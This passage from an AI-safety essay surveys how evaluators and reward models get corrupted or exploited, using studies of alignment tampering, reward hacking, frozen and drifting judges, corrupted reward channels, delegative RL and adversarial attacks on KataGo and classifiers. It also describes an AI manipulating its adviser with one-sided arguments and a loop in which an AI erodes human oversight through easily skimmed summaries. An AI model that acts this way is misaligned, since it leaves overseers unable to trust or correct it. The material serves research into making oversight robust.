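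On manipulated questions, Llama-3.1-8B finished higher with a frozen judge (87.7%) than with the defence (85.2%), while Qwen-2.5-7B finished higher with the defence (81.7%) than with a frozen judge (79.4%). These were single runs, and both models ended below where they had started under either method. Probes on one subject gave little protection on others. Safety probes raised Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality by 10.7 points on safety questions, but by only about 3 on general knowledge and reasoning.

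### Preferences learned from the policy's own outputs

Keeping the judge in a separate model removes the shared weights, but the judge may still learn from what the policy writes. Suppose the best-written bridge reports happen to recommend one steel supplier, and the council officer prefers them because they are clear. Her comparisons record which report she chose but not why, so a reward model trained on them may learn to give higher scores to reports that name the supplier.

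Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy with this kind of flaw. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. The team then built training pairs in the usual way. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a pair. In 41.2% of pairs only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the worst did. When people did the ranking in a separate survey, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

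Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings did the opposite, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs. Its average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without. Under the formula that turns reward scores into predicted choices, a lead of 0.61 means about a 65% chance that the rater would prefer the version with the word. GPT-4.1 itself was unchanged, but training on its rankings of a skewed set of answers corrupted its successor, the reward model.

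Optimisation then amplified the bias. Two standard training methods raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19.4% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Nine other biases, including sexist claims, brand promotion and self-preservation, also grew under best-of-n. This "alignment tampering" can happen without the policy intending to tamper or knowing that it is in training.

Much of this increase would have happened with a sound evaluator. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without the word when content was similar, and the share still rose as n grew. This policy's good answers tended to contain the word, so selecting for quality also selected for the word. To isolate the biased reward model's contribution, the team used it to train two ordinary models in which the word had no link to quality. The share of answers mentioning AI rose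 from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A contaminated reward model can therefore pass its bias to a clean policy, but the effect is much weaker than the rise to 100% suggests.

Even a weak link between bias and quality can increase the bias. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share didn't rise when they were no better. Bias also grew when only 5% of the pairs in an otherwise ordinary dataset favoured the word. However, the team had to train the link into their policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce one.

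### Stale judges and drifting judges

Freezing the judge's weights prevents both kinds of damage. Optimisation can still exploit the judge's errors, and as the policy improves, the judge scores outputs unlike any in its training data.

How much this matters depends on the judge's job. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a critic, a model that reads an attempt and writes advice for the next one. Freezing the critic lowered scores across four tasks by about 8 points on average for one model and 6 for another. In simulated science experiments, one agent scored 82.9 with an updated critic, 79.1 with no critic and 68.6 with a frozen one, so outdated advice was worse than none. However, the critic they updated only gave advice. A separate reward model scored every attempt, and they acknowledge that a biased reward model would mislead the critic too.

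In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an AI system revise the scoring rules while a policy was being trained on writing and role-play. They also trained a policy from the start on the final version of the rules. It scored 5.1 points lower in role-play and 0.7 lower in writing than the policy trained on the changing rules, so rules that suit a mature policy aren't necessarily the best ones for an immature policy. Before adopting a revision, the system compares it with the current rules on the same recorded outputs and can reject it. Removing the option to reject lowered the role-play score by 1.8 points. But such a check depends on what it measures. The optimiser in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* promoted an empty rubric because the measured error had fallen.

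*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a frozen critic went on ranking responses about as accurately as before in runs where training went normally. Its accuracy fell noticeably in one unhealthy run, where the policy had almost stopped finishing its responses, but only from 0.968 to 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best cut-off between good and bad responses moved, ranging from 0.33 to 0.64 in the healthy runs. A frozen critic may therefore stay useful for comparing two outputs even after its original cut-off has become wrong.

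A judge can change with the policy without getting worse. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which a question-writer, a solver and a judge all train together. After each round, the researchers tested the judge on RM-Bench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, though it fell slightly on the easiest comparisons. This repeated testing is close to the test for corruption that no one has yet run on human evaluators.

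The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains a model to write yes-or-no criteria that separate the policy's current answers. If a fraction p of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns a reward of p(1 − p), which is largest when half of them do. Swapping every yes and no leaves the reward unchanged, so "cites a source" and "cites no source" earn the same reward, and the evaluator could come to favour worse answers. To prevent this, the method adds answers that already have a quality ranking, and a frozen model applies the criteria. With these safeguards, updated criteria improved the policy more than old ones on all four writing tests. Removing the ranked answers lowered the evaluator's average accuracy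 only from 58.1% to 56.9%, so the danger was mostly theoretical in that experiment.

Several methods freeze part of the evaluator, or freeze it for part of the time. In *EvoLM* (2026), the model that writes the marking criteria keeps learning while the judge that applies them stays fixed. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes robot training that freezes the evaluator during each round and refreshes it between rounds. In single runs of two physical tasks, this worked better than freezing the evaluator permanently. Freezing within rounds keeps the marks consistent, but it can't prevent collapse by itself. Zhu and colleagues' models also marked all the answers in a round before updating, and the damage still built up from round to round.

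How an evaluator changes between rounds depends on who supplies the corrections. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also describes a judge of driving decisions whose correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85 after an AI agent revised its rubric and human experts settled the disagreements. Retraining a reward model on fresh feedback helps less each time. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a fixed reference model labelled the policy's new outputs, and the gains levelled off after three rounds.

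Fresh labels helped less in Hahm and colleagues' experiment because they still didn't record why an answer had won. Retraining the reward model hardly slowed the bias until the fourth and fifth rounds. By then nearly all the policy's new answers mentioned AI, so the winning and losing answers usually both did, and the word was less strongly associated with winning. The answers also improved more slowly.

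Where correct answers exist, supplying a few may be enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a model trained for a long time on its own evaluations, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this. The experiment didn't establish whether the judge had become worse or the policy had merely learned to exploit it. Monitoring can also require few reference marks. With 32, Zhu and colleagues estimated an average fidelity of 90.5% for a healthy model and 73.3% for a damaged one, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. Their reference marks came from GPT-5, a far more capable model than the ones in training. Developers of the most capable models may have no such grader.

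## Why the damage may be permanent

A damaged evaluator can stay damaged because nobody notices, or because nobody has a sound version to restore. Even if it recovers, people may be unable to reverse the decisions they made on its advice.

The damage is hard to notice because the evaluator is often the instrument that would reveal it. If the council officer now believes that the steel has eleven years left, she will probably confirm her recent marks when she reviews them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could get worse over time. A tired or disengaged overseer approves plans quickly if the explanation reads well. If developers count those approvals as successes and retrain the system on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful oversight even less likely. The paper describes this loop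 as a possibility and doesn't measure it. The problem is much smaller where someone already knows the right answers. For example, testing a judge on a list of sums will show whether it has become worse at arithmetic.

Once someone notices the damage, repairing it requires a record of the evaluator's earlier judgement. A model's saved weights are a complete record, but the closest equivalent for a person is her old decisions. The town could ask the officer to re-mark ten reports from her first week, and a large shift in the marks would suggest that her judgement had changed. But this wouldn't show which marks were right, or how she would once have marked a report on a different kind of bridge.

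Decisions based on a damaged evaluator's judgment can cause harm that lasts after the evaluator recovers. Suppose the town trusts the eleven years, cancels its corrosion survey and spends the repair money on a school. If the officer recovers a year later, the money is gone and nobody has the measurements she now wants. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) studied a small version of this problem in AI agents that use tools to gather evidence. It compared sound evidence, misleading evidence and no evidence. Misleading evidence could leave an agent worse off than no evidence, mainly when it kept steering the agent off course and prevented it from recovering.

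### When the observed reward is all an agent has

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, showed formally why an agent may be unable to detect bad ratings. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state gives a reward. They then split the reward in two. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what the designers care about, and the observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

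R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In a sound state, the observed reward equals the true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

Although each state's observed reward is fixed, this model can describe corruption as well as exploitation if the state includes the evaluator's condition. "The officer has read no reports" and "the officer believes in the eleven years" are then different states, and her marks reflect the value of the advice less accurately in the second.

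Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Under their no-free-lunch theorem, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Two mirror-image environments show why. Suppose an environment runs for 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best policy would earn 90 in total and the worst 10. A second environment looks identical to the agent, but each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns 70 in the first, it earns 30 in the second, where the best policy also earns 90. Its regret is then 20 in the first and 60 in the second. Whatever the agent does, the two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

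The robot has the same problem. The reward for standing in the shower may be an error, but so may the reward for baking a cake, and repeating either action won't reveal whether its reward is correct.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the theorem allows observed reward to have no connection with true reward. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even with a limited number of corrupt states, plentiful good states and no traps. In some of these environments, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, and does not try to inflate it, still does almost as badly as possible. The agent settles on the observed reward that seems the best sign of true value, which may come from a corrupt state. Since it learns a state's reward only by being there, nothing it observes elsewhere can correct the mistake.

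### Checking a state from outside it

The remedy is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose at most k states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret falls to zero over time if it can reach every state from every other, and if it can observe each state's reward either from a state guaranteed not to be corrupt or from more than 2k states. Among observations from 2k + 1 states, at least k + 1 are correct, so the correct ones form a majority.

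Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. From both states, the agent sees a reward of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These values must be true, because if either were false, both states would be corrupt. If the agent could see each state's reward only from inside that state and saw the same two numbers, the true values could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

The outside information could come from a careful human evaluation in a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors, or from stories, which describe many situations and are available in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable, because her actions mostly provide information about the value of states she can soon reach. For the town, the equivalent of a sound state is an engineer who has the survey data and hasn't read the reports.

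The guarantee suits errors that depend on where the agent is when it observes, such as errors from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that systematic mistakes in human judgement probably need different assumptions. If everyone at the council overrates precise figures, consulting more members only adds observers who make the same mistake.

Agents must also act on the outside information they receive. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) placed language models in Everitt and colleagues' setting and gave them a verified record of the reward channel. The models were better at recognising a corrupt channel than a sound one. The paper also reproduced an earlier finding that models can state the right reasoning and still go for the immediate reward.

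When outside information isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which limits how strongly the agent selects for observed reward. They tested it in a small grid world with several good tiles and one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents observed about the same reward, but their true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.

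### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Everitt and colleagues' positive result assumes that the agent can always leave a bad state. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, studied what happens when it can't. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in risks the trap with its first action, so no strategy does well in both.

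Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Most theories of learning avoid it by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, or by judging the agent only on what it could still achieve after its mistakes. By that second standard, an agent in Hell counts as a success, because no action there would do better. Kosoy adds that many standard algorithms explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

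Her solution is to give the agent an adviser. On each round the agent either acts for itself or lets the adviser act and watches. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least some small chance, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. The adviser therefore doesn't have to be skilful, and where every action is safe, it can even choose at random.

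The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed period.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps.
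3. If not, it delegates and learns from what the adviser does.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

Kosoy proves that for a long enough planning horizon h, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about, the agent's average regret is at most proportional to h^(−1/4). The number of delegations grows roughly as h^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and delegations rise about tenfold. So with a long horizon, the agent does nearly as well as if it had known the environment from the start, and the share of rounds on which it needs help shrinks as the horizon grows. But the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and a hundred times as many hypotheses makes the bound over a thousand times weaker.

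Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues allow infinitely many states by assuming that what the agent learns in one state partly carries over to similar ones. Their guarantee weakens quickly as states take more numbers to describe. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes a state, and about 4 million times as many if it takes ten. They also measure regret against the mentor, their name for the adviser, so an agent that copies a damaged mentor can meet the guarantee and still do badly.

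### Corrupt states as traps

Kosoy's forum post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* extends the method to corrupt states, in which the adviser and the reward signal both become unreliable. Agents usually resolve uncertainty by exploring, but an agent that entered a corrupt state to find out whether it was good would lose its means of finding out. It might receive the highest reward and the adviser's approval even if the state was bad. Kosoy's algorithm therefore treats any state that a hypothesis labels corrupt as an inescapable state with zero reward, so the agent avoids it like any other trap.

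Under certain assumptions, the method is very likely to keep an agent's reward and advice channels from ever being corrupted. MIRI says it ensures this, which is slightly too strong because the theorem leaves a small chance that the algorithm drops the true hypothesis.

The assumptions matter more, and one is that the adviser's own actions never lead from a sound state to a corrupt one. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, which covers a related method where only the adviser sees the reward, gives a simple example in which corrupting the adviser requires an action the adviser would never take. The assumption is plausible for drugging the officer or tampering with her screen, but much less plausible for the damage in the bridge example, which comes from reading reports. She sees no danger in opening another report and would do it herself, so an agent that learned from her which actions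 are safe would conclude that sending her reports is safe.

Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for people, since it assumes an adviser who can already avoid every catastrophe. MIRI describes a later variant with weaker conditions, in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the adviser couldn't prevent alone.

In an online exchange with Kosoy, another researcher agreed that an agent shouldn't explore a state in which something has scrambled the adviser's brain. But the researcher objected that the algorithm must start with the right hypotheses, and that finding them seems to be the main difficulty. Kosoy replied that this should be no harder than finding the hypotheses any generally intelligent AI would need anyway. The researcher doubted this, expecting many more hypotheses to describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy answered that any AI capable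 enough to be dangerous must already have sophisticated models of the world, including its people, so modelling the adviser as well shouldn't be much harder.

The critic also imagined an AI building a complicated gadget that the adviser doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy answered that the adviser wouldn't build something she didn't understand, so the AI wouldn't either. For complicated plans, the adviser would keep a diary of her reasoning, and the AI would have to add an explanation that she could have written herself and would find convincing. Kosoy acknowledged this is not enough to prevent manipulation, because the AI could write down only the arguments for a plan. When the critic asked whether the method was just a more efficient way of having a person review every action, Kosoy said the current version more or less was.

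Kosoy pointed out that real corruption is gradual and a real adviser would avoid most of it but not all. The critic said this was closer to the objection but not exactly it. Kosoy agreed that her model is extremely simplified in this respect but still considered it progress. She added that the related method already allows for partial corruption. She expects a better version to draw on quantilisation, so that an agent that stays close to its adviser's behaviour falls into traps, or accumulates corruption, only at a low rate.

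### A small model of damage and recovery

A low risk in each round can still add up to a high risk over many rounds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the chance of avoiding it altogether. They show that, in general, an algorithm must keep asking its mentor for help or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. When the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, however, both the risk and the rate of asking can approach zero.

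The same multiplication applies to an evaluator. Suppose each query has a chance p of damaging it permanently. The chance of damage within n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is about 1 − e^(−pn) when p is small. If a damaged evaluator instead has a chance r of recovering at each step, with one query per step, the share of time it spends damaged settles at

p / (p + r).

The table uses a recovery chance of one in 1,000. All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or r for a real evaluator.

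| Chance of damage per query | Damaged within 100,000 queries | Damaged within 3 million queries | Share of time damaged, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9% |

Whether a small rate of damage is tolerable depends mostly on whether the evaluator can recover. At a damage rate of one in a million, an evaluator that can't recover will almost certainly fail eventually, while one that can recover will work 99.9% of the time.

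Selection raises the chance of damage per query if damaging outputs tend to earn high ratings. Suppose a reward model chooses the best of 100 drafts and the officer reads only the winner. The winner can be up to 100 times as likely to damage her as an ordinary draft, so a chance of one in a million could rise to one in 10,000. At that rate, the risk of permanent damage would reach 10% after about 1,050 winners. If she rates all 100 drafts herself, her risk per round is also about one in 10,000, because she reads 100 ordinary drafts. A system that composes its messages to get high ratings could raise the chance much further.

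Even if a damaged evaluator recovers, it may already have approved something that nobody can reverse. Suppose that at each step it has a one in 10,000 chance of approving something irreversible and a one in 1,000 chance of recovering. About 9% of episodes of damage would lead to an irreversible decision. If damage begins once every million queries on average, the chance of at least one such decision over 3 million queries is about 24%, compared with about 95% if the evaluator never recovered.

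Damage can also become permanent if operators delete the last clean backup before they notice the problem. Suppose they have a one in 1,000 chance per step of noticing the damage, and they delete each backup after 1,000 steps. They would notice too late in 37% of cases, and the risk of permanent damage over 3 million queries would be about 67%. Keeping backups for 10,000 steps would reduce that risk to about 0.01%.

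### Restoring, replacing and cross-checking

Whether damage to a model is permanent depends largely on whether its operators notice it while they still have a copy from before the damage began. A restored copy still has its old weakness, so if the search continues unchanged, the next query is as likely to damage it as before.

Operators might try to repair the weakness instead, but a repair may hold only against a search of limited strength. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected flawed reward functions and used them to train new policies from scratch, which did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the paper advises training new policies for the same number of steps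 as in the repair. It also cites McKinney and colleagues (2023), who found that reward functions learned from human feedback during one training run can fail to train a fresh policy, so even an intact old reward model may be of little use for starting again.

Human evaluators can't be restored from a backup, but the effects of AI persuasion fade, which suggests that people often recover without help if they get a break from the source.

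Replacing the officer works if her successor forms his own judgement. If he learns the job from her notes and past marks, he may inherit the belief in the eleven years without seeing the reports that caused it. Someone also has to decide to replace her, and a manager who knows the reports only through her marks has little reason to. If the evaluator is a whole population, as when a system seeks the approval of the general public, replacement is impossible because there is nobody outside the population to take over.

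Independent evaluators can reveal damage that none of them would detect alone. If three evaluators are each unreliable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, two or more are unreliable at once only about 0.03% of the time. Disagreement between two evaluators shows that something is wrong but not which one to trust, so a third is valuable.

Shared causes of error remove much of this benefit. If one misleading article affects all three evaluators 0.5% of the time, the majority is unreliable at least that often, and adding more evaluators who read the same article won't help. Selection makes shared failures more likely, because a search that must satisfy all three evaluators keeps only the outputs they all approve, including any that exploit a shared weakness. The town would therefore learn more from one engineer with a corrosion survey than from two more officers with the same forty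 reports.

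## What adversarial training repairs and what it leaves

Restoring or replacing an evaluator seldom removes the weakness that a search exploited. The usual repair is adversarial training, which runs as a loop:

1. A search looks for inputs that the evaluator gets wrong.
2. A trusted source supplies the correct label for each one.
3. Developers retrain the evaluator on those inputs with their correct labels.
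4. A fresh search attacks the retrained evaluator, and the loop starts again.

For the town's reward model, the search would produce reports that the model marks too highly, and an engineer with the corrosion survey would mark them correctly. After retraining on the engineer's marks, the model should no longer reward an invented figure for the life of the steel.

The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the best-known version, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues devised for image classifiers. Training chooses the weights θ to minimise

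E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε.

Here x is an image, y is its label, and the loss L is high when the classifier is wrong. The maximum represents the search, which computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, pulls the image back if it has moved more than ε from the original, and repeats.

Adversarial training needs a description of what the search may do and a source of correct labels. For images, the limit ε defines the allowed changes, and if it is small enough that a person would hardly notice them, the original label still applies. With a larger ε the original label may be wrong, because the search can turn a handwritten 9 into a 4 by deleting part of its loop. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concerns classifiers that have been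 trained to ignore small changes and also ignore some that matter. Bridge reports have no obvious ε, because adding two letters turns "safe" into "unsafe", while a complete rewrite may leave the advice the same.

### Errors that random tests miss

Even with perfect labels, a learner can be right almost everywhere and still make errors that a search can easily find. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with a task that has an exact answer. They drew points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A neural network had to classify each point by the sphere it came from.

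After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. The team then started from correctly classified points and moved them along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's loss. This search found errors, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

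The geometry is hard to picture but easy to calculate. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator you care to draw. A patch of errors around one pole that covers just 1% of the surface therefore reaches nearly to the equator, and so comes close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

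Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Errors are still avoidable. A simpler network, whose boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly from about 50 million points. When trained on one million points, it again made no errors in 10 million random samples per sphere, yet well over half of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were wrong. The wrong numbers cancelled out on typical points, but a search could look for points where they didn't. The team also started this network at an error-free solution and continued ordinary training. Errors appeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss kept falling, because the training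 did not target the worst case. Further ordinary training could undo repairs to an evaluator in the same way.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack and with a modest amount of data. So part of the difficulty comes from how standard networks learn. Gilmer and colleagues also found that the bound was much looser for handwritten digits, where errors could in principle lie about five times as far from a typical image as they did for an ordinary network. Adversarial training could therefore help even if the ordinary error rate stays the same.

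### Attack and repair in Go

The board game Go should suit adversarial training unusually well. The rules define exactly what an attacker may do, and the final score gives every game a correct label. The best programs are also far stronger than any person.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained adversaries in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network the adversaries could query but not inspect. The first adversary, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power, won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. To prevent this, the team barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and ran the attack again.

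The second adversary won in a different way. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be safe, then captured the ring. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version playing at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Both adversaries lost to amateurs, so they didn't beat KataGo by being better at Go overall.

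KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program and found that it never lost to the original adversary. They then trained that adversary further against the new program, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had used, and it won 92% of games. Another adversary, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, won 91% of games at a moderate level of search. Wu also added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but a further circular attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

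Nine rounds of adversarial training gave a defender some protection but left it vulnerable to new attacks. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender against the latest adversary and then an adversary against the new defender. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 90% of games against it at one level of search and 42% when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Training that adversary took 26% of the computing power used to train the defender. A separate adversary, which had not been trained against the earlier defenders, needed less than 5%. It won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

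Some of the middle rounds show that an attack can fail because the attacker is poorly trained, even if the defence is weak. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did rather badly against the defender it was trained to beat, but the final adversary beat those defenders even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the defenders were no more robust than the last one. Someone who had stopped at one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

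In a comment on the forum post *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggested that the errors survive so many examples because circular positions can differ in so many ways. They vary in the size of the ring, the strength of the group inside it, how much room each group has, and whether one ring contains another. These combine into a vast number of cases, and a program playing itself meets few of them. An adversary that finds one case that works gains little by looking for another, so each round of the loop tends to supply many examples of one or two mistakes. Searching for mistakes also takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences.

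The type of network doesn't seem to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, instead of KataGo's usual network. The program lost 78% of games to an adapted circular attack.

In March 2026, Wu said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, which raises the separate question of whether a more sample-efficient learner would too.

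The Go results are strong evidence that a repair can fail even when both requirements of the loop are met. They are evidence only about exploitation, not about damage to the evaluator, because the attacked copy of KataGo was frozen, so losing to an adversary did not change how it played against other opponents.

### Where repairs have worked better

The nonprofit Redwood Research tried the loop on language in 2022. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and paid contractors to find injuries it missed. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find such a miss, from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that helped rewrite the text. It didn't worsen performance on ordinary text.

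That gain is real but modest. A contractor using the tool for eight hours would find about 18 failures instead of 37. The team had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, and later wrote that they had fallen well short. The result supports the view that adversarial training makes a classifier harder to attack. It provides little evidence about labelling, because people can usually recognise an injury when they read about one.

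More thinking time can help models resist attacks without any adversarial training. In January 2025 OpenAI researchers published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Letting the models reason for longer often drove the success rate of attacks towards zero, although nobody had trained them against those attacks. Extra reasoning helped less where the rules were ambiguous, because a request could exploit the ambiguity however long the model thought. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning itself, by getting a model to cut it short or waste it.

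This is encouraging for an evaluator's careless mistakes, such as accepting a colon as an answer, but less so for mistakes that remain after further checking. Extra search helped KataGo defeat some adversaries but not others. This seems to have depended on whether looking further ahead exposed the error or repeated it.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a policy to produce poor, unusual answers that a reward model scored highly. They used disagreement between reward models to identify these answers, then added them to the reward model's training. Policies then trained more stably against the repaired model and exploited it less. This is the closest case to the evaluators at issue here, and it suggests that a few rounds of repair can allow a useful amount of extra optimisation. But because the method relies on disagreement, it misses mistakes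 that the reward models share.

These results bear on an old dispute. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the "weird squiggles" that adversarial inputs expose in a trained network. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

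*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then searched for changes to images that would alter the classifiers' answers. The successful changes also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The changes were fairly small, at most 30 on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. So the repaired classifiers' remaining weak points were close to people's.

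The Go results seem a better guide to evaluators than Gaziv's results on image classifiers. Gaziv's classifiers had to withstand only limited changes to natural photographs, whereas an adversary in Go may steer the game anywhere the rules allow, and a search for highly rated reports has at least as much freedom. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore better supported for open-ended evaluators than for image classifiers.

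### Who labels the inputs that mislead people?

Gaziv's result is also worrying, because if a well-repaired model has nearly the same weak points as a person, a search for inputs that fool the model is also a search for inputs that mislead people. The next step of the loop relies on a person to label those inputs correctly.

Wei Dai made this objection in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, about an evaluator that tells a very capable AI how good a situation would be. He argued that it is hard to say what "attacks" to train against, because such an AI could bring about almost any situation, and that the labels cannot come from nearby examples, as they do with photographs. People would have to label whatever the search turns up. He thought this would be slow and costly with today's methods, which need a lot of labels, and "scary" if people's own values have adversarial inputs.

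The first of two dangers is a wrong label. The loop can only detect places where the evaluator disagrees with the person who labels. Suppose the search finds 1,000 overrated reports, and the council officer marks 900 of them correctly but wrongly accepts the evaluator's marks for the other 100. Retraining fixes the 900 but reinforces the marks for the 100, so later rounds will find no disagreement to correct there. Even if the loop worked perfectly, it would copy the officer's judgement exactly, including the mistakes.

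The second danger is to the officer herself. Suppose again that the chance of lasting damage is one in a million for an ordinary text and one in 10,000 for a strongly selected one. Labelling 10,000 ordinary texts would carry a risk of about 1%, and labelling 10,000 selected texts about 63%. The real figures may be far lower. But Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up an AI's bias after a few hundred trials, even though no one had searched for the most misleading items.

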